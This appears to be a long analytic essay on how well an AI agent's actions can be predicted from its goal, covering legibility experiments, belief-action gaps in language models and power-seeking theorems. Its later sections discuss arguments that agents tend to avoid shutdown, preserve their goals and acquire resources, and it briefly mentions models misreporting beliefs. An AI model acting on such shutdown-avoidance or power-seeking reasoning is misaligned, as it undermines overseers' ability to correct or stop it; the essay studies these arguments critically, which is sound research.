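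The main example in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. An observer who knows the target expects the hand to move in a straight line, but for much of the way that path could lead to either object. If the hand first swings out to the side, away from the wrong object, its target is obvious early on, but an observer who knew the target wouldn't have expected the detour. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting. People write neatly when someone else has to read the result, but nobody expects neat writing in a diary.

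They score predictability as exp(−C), where C is the cost the observer assigns to the path, such as its length. To score legibility, they first use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of the true goal given the motion so far, assuming that paths become exponentially less likely as C increases. The score is the average of this probability over the whole motion, with more weight on the early part. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses essentially the same definitions.

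To test whether the conflict is real, the researchers made two videos each of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, all reaching for one of two nearby objects. One video scored higher on predictability and the other on legibility. The researchers recruited 432 people online and told some of them the goal. These people drew the path they expected, watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched it. Others watched one video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

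Overall, people rated the predictable motion 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. They guessed correctly sooner with the legible motion, averaging 6.75 on a scale that combined speed and accuracy, against 5.73 with the predictable motion. Guessing at random times would have scored about 2.5. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

HERB was an exception, because people found its legible motion at least as predictable as its direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came from the side. Another expected it to push against the other object for support. All five knew the robot's goal but disagreed about which movements would be easy or sensible for a machine like HERB. People are likely to have the same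 difficulty with any system whose abilities are unfamiliar to them.

In a second study, with 297 usable responses, exaggerating the dot's motion by letting it stray further from the expected path made it easier to read, but only up to a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme version were less confident halfway through and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. Motion can also surprise people who are already sure of the goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) mentions sudden replanning, jitter and implausible recoveries. An evaluator who has confidently identified a system's goal may therefore still be bad at predicting its next action.

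### Agents more capable than the observer

On the grid, the observer can work out the best routes as well as the robot can. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the observer is weaker than the player he watches. Yudkowsky predicts that Kasparov will win but cannot predict his moves. He says he plays chess too poorly to distinguish Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster move by move, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. But he argues that believing Kasparov is the better player still changes how he expects the game to end.

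Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* argues more generally that when an agent is much smarter than we are in some domain, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. In its example, a human plays chess against Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, and before each of the program's moves writes down how likely each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The human has the same expectations about the next move of either program, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

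The difference appears when a program makes a move the opponent thought unlikely. If the program is Deep Blue, the opponent has probably missed something and should expect to lose sooner. If it is RandomBlue, the random draw has probably produced a bad move, and the opponent's chances have improved. So knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win, and is good at it, gives the opponent information that isn't in their move-by-move forecasts.

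A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that there is nothing remarkable about being able to predict a system's results but not its actions. If we set a thermostat to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This seems right. An agent needn't be clever for its results to be more predictable than its actions, as long as it corrects for whatever pushes it off course. But the thermostat's actions are hard to predict for a different reason than Deep Blue's. A weather forecast would help us predict when the heating will come on, whereas we can already see Deep Blue's whole board and still can't work out the best move.

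*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a 2025 page on the website If Anyone Builds It, restated the argument using Stockfish 17, a modern chess program, and extended it to AI systems that act in the real world. It argues that the smarter these systems are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they will do, but the easier it is to predict that they will achieve their goals.

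Predicting an outcome from a goal is easier in chess because we know that Stockfish is trying to checkmate its opponent, and its superiority over people is well documented. We may not know the goal of an AI system acting in the world, and "it will get whatever it wants" predicts very little until someone specifies what it wants. The goal must also be achievable. Two copies of Stockfish can play each other with equal skill and the same aim, but they can't both win.

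### A proof of unpredictability

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that it is impossible to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its goals, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

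At most, this shows that nobody can predict all of them. Yampolskiy himself says that predictions can be better than random. For example, the observer of the robot with the diagonal goal can't say whether it will go right or up, but is sure that it won't go left.

Some decisions also remain easy. A superintelligence that wanted to reach the square six to the right by the shortest route would move right six times, as a child would. Arbital makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that we already know the best play. Even the most intelligent player cannot beat a careful person at noughts and crosses.

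The proof also leaves room for bounds on what an agent will do. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities, and an Arbital article, which argues that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. These bounds hold whatever the agent's goal is. Bounds derived from a goal are less reliable. On the grid, we can safely predict that the agent will never go left because we know every route. In a more complex world, a smarter agent might know of a tunnel that we don't, with its entrance on the left.

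The proof also treats predicting a decision as equivalent to being able to make it, which is true only of unaided people. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its likely move by running a second copy of the program on the same position, without getting any better at chess. But this method requires the program, so it would not help someone who knew only its goal.

Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, leaving us to aim for safer AI. A safe system must never do certain things, and we may be able to establish that it won't do them without knowing what it will do instead. The proof doesn't address the harder question of whether we can establish this for a system that understands its options better than we do.

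### What a predicted result leaves out

Yampolskiy also writes that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe. He doesn't say how he would count them, but we can count the routes on the grid that do damage.

Suppose a flower bed lies two squares to the right of the robot's starting point and one up. Of the 20 shortest routes to the diagonal goal, 9 cross it. An observer who is certain that the robot will arrive, and who thinks it has no preference among those routes, should put the chance of trampled flowers at 45 per cent. Making the robot a better planner may make its arrival more certain, but it does not lower that figure, and a better planner may also find a shorter route through the greenhouse. This problem is easy to miss in chess because only the result of the game matters, not how many pawns Stockfish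 gives up.

If the robot cares about the flowers even slightly, it can take one of the other 11 routes, which are just as short, and the chance of damage falls to zero. If it slightly enjoys walking on them, the chance rises to 100 per cent. "Its goal is to reach that square" describes all three robots equally accurately. When the goal is straight ahead and a flower bed is in the middle of the only shortest route, the observer can confidently predict the damage, unless the robot cares more about the flowers than about avoiding the two extra moves needed to go round them.

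## What besides the goal must be known to predict an action?

The observer of the robot on the grid had a large advantage because they both had the same correct map. Usually an observer has to work out what an agent believes as well as what it wants.

### One goal, opposite actions

Suppose a woman walks into a shared kitchen to get coffee. The cupboard is on the left and the fridge is on the right. She will go left if she believes the coffee is in the cupboard and right if she believes it is in the fridge. She wants coffee in both cases, so knowing her goal isn't enough to predict which way she will turn.

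Suppose we know that the coffee is in the cupboard and the milk is in the fridge, and we see her open the fridge. She may want milk and know where it is, or she may want coffee and be wrong about where it is. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about what people believe and want, includes similar cases. In some questions, a person is about to open a container that doesn't hold the object they supposedly want, so either they are wrong about where that object is or they want a different one.

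How we should resolve the ambiguity depends on what we thought she wanted beforehand. If coffee and milk seemed equally likely, and she has a 90 per cent chance of knowing where things are, then there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants milk. But if she has just been complaining about needing coffee, we might have put coffee at 95 per cent. The probability that she wants coffee and is mistaken is then 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and the probability that she wants milk and is right is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. So she is about twice as likely to want coffee and have opened the wrong door as to want milk and have opened the right one.

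*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a general version of this calculation. For a single action *a*, goal *g* and belief *b*, it comes down to

P(*g*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*b*) × P(*a* | *b*, *g*).

The last term depends on both the goal and the belief, so someone who knows only the goal must average it over everything the agent might believe. In the kitchen, if we know only that she wants coffee, we can predict a left turn only as confidently as we think she knows where the coffee is.

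Beliefs about other people matter in the same way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a poker player who bluffs because she expects her opponent to fold. If she expected him to call, she would play the same hand differently, even though she would still want to win his money.

### Abilities, options, competing goals and decision rules

Even an agent whose goal and beliefs we know may lack the ability to act on them, or have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these cases. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, choosing among three to five blocks of unknown height. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. In a separate task, the researchers asked it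 only to estimate the height of one block, which told them how well it could measure. They used those results to simulate the towers it would build if it made full use of that skill, and then scored it by

(actual height − height with random blocks) / (height with full use of ability − height with random blocks).

Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm. If a model measures well enough that its towers should average 17 cm, but they actually average 16 cm, it scores one half.

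Most of the eight models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. These models date from spring 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are out of date. But the results show that someone can know a system's goal, test its abilities and still expect too much of it.

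The grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues involves both options and competing goals. In some mazes, a locked door stood between the language model and the goal square, so the model had to fetch a key first. It always did, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Nobody could have noticed this attraction in the mazes with a door, because the model needed the key to reach the goal.

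The decision rule can vary too, even when the stakes are the same. Besides stating error costs or a probability threshold, Smolin and Wilder sometimes presented the trade-off to their models as a bet. A bet that wins two points or loses one, for instance, has the same one-third threshold as the kidney example, so a system that maximised expected value would switch at the same point however the choice was phrased. Weaker models switched at different points, and often needed a higher probability before they would act if acting meant placing a bet. In the strongest models, these differences largely disappeared. (Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the reluctance to bet, in which case the models might have been following a consistent rule with a different goal.)

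Some behaviour may not come from weighing beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The second explanation is more likely if the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical. The dog wants to get into the garden in either case, but only a dog that is trying to deceive its owner will try something else when the owner stops believing it.

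### How far the goal and the decision rule get us

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how well we could predict an agent if we knew its goal and decision rule exactly and had watched it for as long as we liked. Their answer applies to agents whose behaviour is guided by a world model, which is a set of cause-and-effect relationships from which the agent predicts what each decision would lead to. The agent need not store these relationships in any recognisable form, as long as it behaves as if it had them. This assumption has some theoretical support. An earlier proof showed that one can recover a model of the environment from a sufficiently general agent, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly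 at random.

Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, and that it is "grounded" in the environment where we have watched it. Being grounded means that it has correct beliefs about what each decision leads to there. We see the circumstances, decisions, outcomes and utilities, and we have enough data to know how often each outcome follows each decision.

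Then something in the environment changes. Many world models fit everything we have seen but make different predictions about what will happen now. For any two decisions, A and B, each model implies a difference in expected utility, which the researchers call the preference gap. If A has the higher expected utility in every model, we know that the agent won't choose B. We can therefore rule out B by finding the model least favourable to A and checking that A still has the higher expected utility.

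Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The observed success rates are as follows:

| | Healthy blood pressure (40% of patients) | Other patients (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 100% | 33% |
| Treatment B | 50% | 33% |

The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in the healthy range. This changes nothing for the 40 per cent who would have been in that range anyway, so the AI still expects A to work for all of them and B for half. But nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy. They may respond like the first group. Or some hidden trait may have affected both their blood pressure and their response to treatment, in which case correcting their blood pressure won't make them respond the same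 way. The AI could have been right about every patient so far while holding almost any belief about how these patients will now respond.

In the worst case for A, the AI believes that A will fail for all of these patients and B will work for all of them. The expected utility of A is then 0.4 and that of B is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, a gap of −0.4. In the best case for A, the AI believes the reverse, so A gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and B gets 0.2, a gap of +0.8. Since the gap could be anywhere between −0.4 and +0.8, we can't say for certain which treatment the AI will prescribe, even though we know that it wants patients to do well and maximises expected utility, and we have unlimited records of its work.

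The range would be narrower if the new situation had been more common before. Suppose 80 per cent of patients already had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates. The gap would then be between +0.2 and +0.6, so the AI would be certain to choose A. With these success rates, the choice becomes certain once more than two thirds of patients already have healthy blood pressure. A bigger difference between the treatments would also make the choice easier to predict. Other things that would help are observing the AI in several environments, then using the observations that give the tightest bounds, and having some causal knowledge, such as that no hidden trait affects both blood pressure and recovery.

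Other changes make the bounds useless. If the AI learns that blood pressure will work differently in some unspecified way, the gap between any two decisions could be as low as −1, its minimum, so we can't rule out any decision however much past behaviour we have seen.

The bounds also get wider if we relax the assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment can be slightly off, the worst cases for A and B fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88 in the researchers' calculation. If the AI notices only differences in utility above a certain size, A has to beat B by more than that before we can rule out B. The AI may also have learned to pursue a proxy for the patient's health. If the proxy is satisfied at least 90 per cent of the time when the patient does well, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to health, both are −1.

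These worst cases may make prediction look harder than it is. They treat a world model in which 60 per cent of patients respond in some bizarre way as no less plausible than one in which everyone with healthy blood pressure responds alike. Most of us would bet on treatment A, and that seems reasonable, but it doesn't justify claiming that the AI will never prescribe B.

### Asking a model what it believes

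We can try to measure a language model's beliefs, most easily by asking it. Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers from each model about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease and a game of hidden roles. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision. They used some of a model's answers about a case to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90 per cent of this advantage over guessing. The beliefs of weaker models predicted their decisions much less well.

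But a belief measured in one conversation may not carry over to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the models' answers came from which line of reasoning they happened to follow.

A model's stated beliefs also leave out some of the information it acts on. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and asked them in a separate conversation to diagnose the patient or decline to. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decision contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability did not, which would not happen if the stated probability included everything the model had picked up about the patient. Adding the decision to the stated probability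 reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. So the stronger model's stated beliefs were close to the ones it seemed to act on. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not catch a sophisticated model deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### The belief-action gap

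Probes avoid the problem of misreporting by reading beliefs from a model's internal activations. Arghal and colleagues used them to reconstruct their model's internal map of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the true map were optimal on the reconstructed one. In these cases the model seems to have had the right goal but a false belief about the grid. Some of the matches must be luck, though, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid.

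*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, went further by estimating both what the model believed and what it valued, then testing whether its actions followed from the two. The researchers again used gpt-oss-20b, this time in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in text and chose one of four moves. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions. For comparison, the researchers also had the model choose a move at each step without any reasoning.

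One set of probes estimated the probability the model assigned to each possible state, meaning the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers estimated values using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from its choices. They fitted a value to each state so that a Boltzmann model choosing among the four states one move away would best reproduce the language model's moves.

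The belief-action gap is the value that the model gives up, by its own estimated beliefs and values, when it makes the move it does:

R = max_*a′* E_*q*[*g*(T(*s*, *a′*))] − E_*q*[*g*(T(*s*, *a*))]

Here *q* is the estimated belief about the current state *s*, T(*s*, *a*) is the state that move *a* leads to, and *g* is the estimated value of a state. In an example the researchers constructed, the agent thinks it could be on any of nine squares. It moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. If the agent knew exactly where it was, it could expect 5.34. The gap leaves out this further 1.39 because it results from the agent's uncertainty, not from a bad choice.

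The average gap was 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 after it, so reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to what its beliefs and values recommended. Judging by the probes, it did not do this by giving the model a clearer idea of where it was. In states the probes hadn't been trained on, their best guess was within one square of the true position 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 60.8 per cent afterwards.

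Other results in the study suggest that the model can have the right information and not use it. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned, and asked it six questions about its surroundings along the way. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong.

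The size of the gap is much less certain, because both the beliefs and the values are estimates. Even a model that always chose the best action given its beliefs and values could show a gap. If the probe places the model one square away from where it believes it is, a sensible step around a wall can look like a step into one. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for the 2,465 decisions where every probe's best guess was correct, and the gap remained, at 0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after. But nearly all of these decisions must have been in states the probes had trained on, since the probes found the exact position in only 13.1 per cent of new states after reasoning. The probes may have memorised which activations went with which square.

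The estimated values are a bigger problem. In new states, they predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's moves when it did not reason first and 45.2 per cent when it did. Guessing among the four possible moves would get 25 per cent, so the figure of 0.467 depends on values that were barely better than guessing. If the values are wrong, so is the "best" move they recommend, and even a perfectly consistent model will appear to have a gap. Because the values were fitted separately for the two conditions, 0.467 and 0.268 also may not be on quite the same scale.

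Assuming that the model wanted to reach the goal square might have worked better. In the earlier mazes with a key and a door, that assumption and competent planning accounted for 98.7 per cent of the same model's moves. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 45.2 per cent, because the mazes differed and several moves can be optimal at once. Still, the 45.2 per cent is only weak evidence that the model had no consistent goal. The researchers may just not have found the right description of it.

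Errors could also exaggerate the improvement. After reasoning, the estimated beliefs were spread over more squares, which tends to make all moves look similarly good. For example, moving up might be two points better than moving down on one square and two points worse on another. An agent that is sure it is on the first square loses two points by moving down, but one that thinks both squares are equally likely loses nothing. So the gap can shrink because the estimates are more spread out, even if the model chooses no better. In the states that the probes hadn't trained on, the estimated beliefs were the most spread out and the gap was the smallest, at 0.316 before reasoning and 0.199 after. If we add back the loss from uncertainty, the total loss in those states hardly changed, from 0.700 to 0.670.

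In a more direct test, Okcu and colleagues changed the model's reasoning to see whether its move changed. They gave it the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, where it had chosen a different move. On average, it gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60 to 67 per cent, and its original move on that grid only 13 to 17 per cent. They also interrupted the model's reasoning and added a single sentence saying that its second choice was the correct move. Even when the model had given its original move a probability of at least 95 per cent, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. The grid and the instruction to reach the goal had not changed, so nobody could have predicted the switch from those alone.

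## Do most goals call for the same means?

A robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, and so does one that wants to fetch tea. An observer who can't tell which drink the robot wants to fetch might still predict that it will avoid the off switch. If the same means serve many goals, we could predict some actions without identifying the goal.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, such as a drive to improve themselves. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general thesis of this kind, known as instrumental convergence. It holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent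 agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His list consists of survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Others have added power. (The word "therefore" covers a separate step, from what would help an agent to what it will pursue.)

Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If that is right, we can't infer a system's final goal from its intelligence, and the convergent means may be all we can predict.

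### Three outcomes

Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which leads to outcome *x*, and action B, which leads to a later choice between *y* and *z*. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we draw a utility for each outcome independently from one continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The agent will choose A only if *x* is the best of the three. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses B with probability 2/3. If B led to a choice among ten outcomes, the probability would be 10/11.

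B has this advantage because the agent will control what happens next. If a coin toss decided between *y* and *z*, B would be worth the average of their utilities instead of the higher one. With uniform utilities, A and B would then be equally likely to be better.

The 2/3 probability reflects our ignorance of the agent's ranking. Any particular agent drawn this way has a definite ranking and will certainly choose either A or B. If we learn that it ranks *x* first, we know it will choose A. Even partial knowledge can reverse the prediction. Suppose we learn only that the agent prefers *x* to *y*. Three rankings remain possible, and *x* comes first in two of them, so the probability of B falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

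### What "most reward functions" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result: in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and follows an optimal policy. A discount rate determines how much later rewards count.

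There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any one reward function, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many rearrangements make each action optimal. An action "tends to be optimal" if no other action has a higher count, whichever reward function we start from.

In the three-outcome example, suppose the rewards are 5, 3 and 1, and the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Outcome *x* gets the 5 in two of them, so B is the better choice in the other four.

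The proof pairs each reward function that favours A with a different one that favours B. Suppose that, once we relabel some states, everything the agent could do after A has a counterpart among the things it could do after B. Then exchanging the rewards of the relabelled states turns any reward function that favours A into one that favours B. In our example, we exchange the rewards of *x* and *y*. The two rearrangements in which *z* gets the 5 also favour B, which gives it the majority.

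Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there on, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the total discounted reward under the best policy, starting from state *s*, and γ is the discount rate. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

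Even so, optimal agents don't always go to the state with more power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. For most reward functions, the first state is a detour, and going there is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state, where every action leads back to the same state. They consider an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters. They prove that such an agent tends not to stay forever in any particular state when it could end up elsewhere. This implies little about an ordinary state. A robot will tend not to idle forever on one spot in a room, but it may well cross that spot. An agent can't pass through shutdown on the way to another state, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.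 Similarly, when a ghost in Pac-Man is about to catch the player from the left, most reward functions favour going right, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

The theorem covers optimal policies in environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues state that it does not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that are far from optimal. The extended result applies to decision procedures that are "retargetable", which roughly means that rearranging the rewards can redirect their choices from one set of actions to another.

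### Sheep and swapped values

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises two objections to this way of counting. One replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a counterpart of everything the agent could do elsewhere, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the three-outcome example, if *x* is shutdown, replacing it with eight separate resting places in Dreamland reduces the probability of B from 2/3 to 2/10.

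Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues have two replies to this, both unattractive. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

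The second reply seems right. A system that wants coffee on a desk gains nothing from having eight ways to count sheep, so it will avoid Dreamland for the same reason it avoids shutdown. But this prediction assumes that the system's goal is something in the outside world, which is reasonable for many of the systems people build.

Thorstad's other objection concerns an agent whose values we know. In an environment from Turner and colleagues' paper, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Thorstad's agent assigns shutdown a value of 3, no state on the left more than 2 and no state on the right more than 1, so it will shut down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the states on the right, it will go right. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is better than every alternative in only about 19 per cent of the possible rearrangements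 of its eight values. But this agent acts on the values it has, so the other 81 per cent don't affect what it will do.

Someone might reply that the agent was lucky to get those values and that similar agents would probably have others. Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, many more rearrangements of the numbers favour crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit a crime.

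This objection is decisive when we know the agent's values, just as learning the ranking settled the choice between A and B. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. When we don't know the values, the objection shows only that we can't learn how likely each rearrangement is by counting them. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent system whose moral learning was far from perfect would still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he distinguishes understanding morality from being motivated by it. There is good evidence that language models can reproduce human moral judgements, but this is much weaker evidence about what will motivate a more capable system.

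### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis on Sia, an imaginary superintelligence who maximises expected utility. Her desires assign each complete way the world could be a number for how much she likes it, and these numbers are drawn at random. Gallow assumes that the numbers are independent of one another, that they all have the same expected value, and that each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it.

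Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first of any two courses of action to the second as the reverse, however elaborate they are. But with three or more options, some can be more likely than others to rank first, and Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, if we draw the utilities of worlds from a normal distribution. The expected utility of an action is an average over the worlds it might bring about, and averaging evens out extremes. If an action leads to one world for certain, its expected utility varies as much as the utility of a single world. If it leads to four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility varies half as much. The more variable action is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three actions with probabilities of about 38,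 33 and 29 per cent.

She is also biased towards keeping her present desires. In a simple case, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them, after which she will choose *a*. Changing them leads to one world, and keeping them leads to whichever she prefers of two others. As in the three-outcome example, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. There are exceptions. Suppose she wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, and pressing either button makes her want to press only the other one. She then has to press the right button now and then to keep pressing the left.

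Her third bias is towards actions that give her more choices later. If she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably not take the first, because she would have to prefer it to all the later ones.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, better technology or more resources. In one of his examples, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with roulette, so if Sia settles on a complete plan at the start, she will probably play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying. A bias towards having more choices is therefore different from a bias towards staying alive.

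The roulette result depends heavily on the assumption that desires for different worlds are independent. Under that assumption, being alive after one round and being alive after two are unrelated prizes, so playing on is like buying more lottery tickets. An agent that cared about almost anything it could do while alive would value those two worlds about equally, so it would have no reason to pull the trigger. Readers of Gallow's posted draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that worlds with features in common shouldn't have independent values.

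Another reader of the draft pointed out that one first move can be strongly preferred even if each complete plan is as likely to beat any other as to lose to it. In the three-outcome example, the plans A, B followed by *y*, and B followed by *z* are evenly matched, but two of the three begin with B. The same reader had earlier described an agent that has a million steps to adjust the thousand numbers that make up the state of the world, and that could begin by acquiring technology or resources. Gallow replied that two biases compete in such a case. More plans may begin with the technology, but their results may be less predictable, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader then changed the example so that neither bias applies. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, and technology doesn't give it more actions to choose from, but only lets it adjust the numbers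 in steps of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The reader thought nearly all the best plans could still begin with technology.

### Can we rank options by power?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about how utilities are distributed. Tarsney's random agent also maximises expected utility, but its utilities for different outcomes need not be independent. He requires only that the distribution over utility functions treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

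He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent has two options, and some ranking places one above the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher option as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to. Each condition must hold for every distribution that meets his requirements.

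For Tarsney, an option gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

| What the more powerful option offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely than the other |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on each in any direction | Practically certain |
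| A counterpart of every lottery the other offers, after swapping outcomes, and more | At least as likely as the other |
| A counterpart of every lottery the other offers, after swapping outcomes, with room to improve on each in any direction | More likely than the other |

These results support part of Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living one could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never takes an option away, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation and that real choices rarely fit the first two rows, because most actions rule out something that another action would have allowed.

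Tarsney and Gallow reach different verdicts partly because they count outcomes differently. Suppose an agent can take *x* now, or fetch a tool first and then take either *x* or *y*. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, fetching the tool never leaves it with a worse outcome. It fetches the tool whenever it prefers *y*, and tosses a coin when it prefers *x*, since it can get *x* either way. If it is equally likely to prefer *x* or *y*, the probability that it fetches the tool is 3/4. In Gallow's model, a complete world includes how the agent got there, so *x* with the tool and *x* without it are different worlds with independent values. Two of the three possible worlds then involve fetching the tool, and the probability is 2/3. If the agent cares mostly about whether it fetches tools, and is as likely to dislike this as to enjoy it, the probability is close to 1/2.

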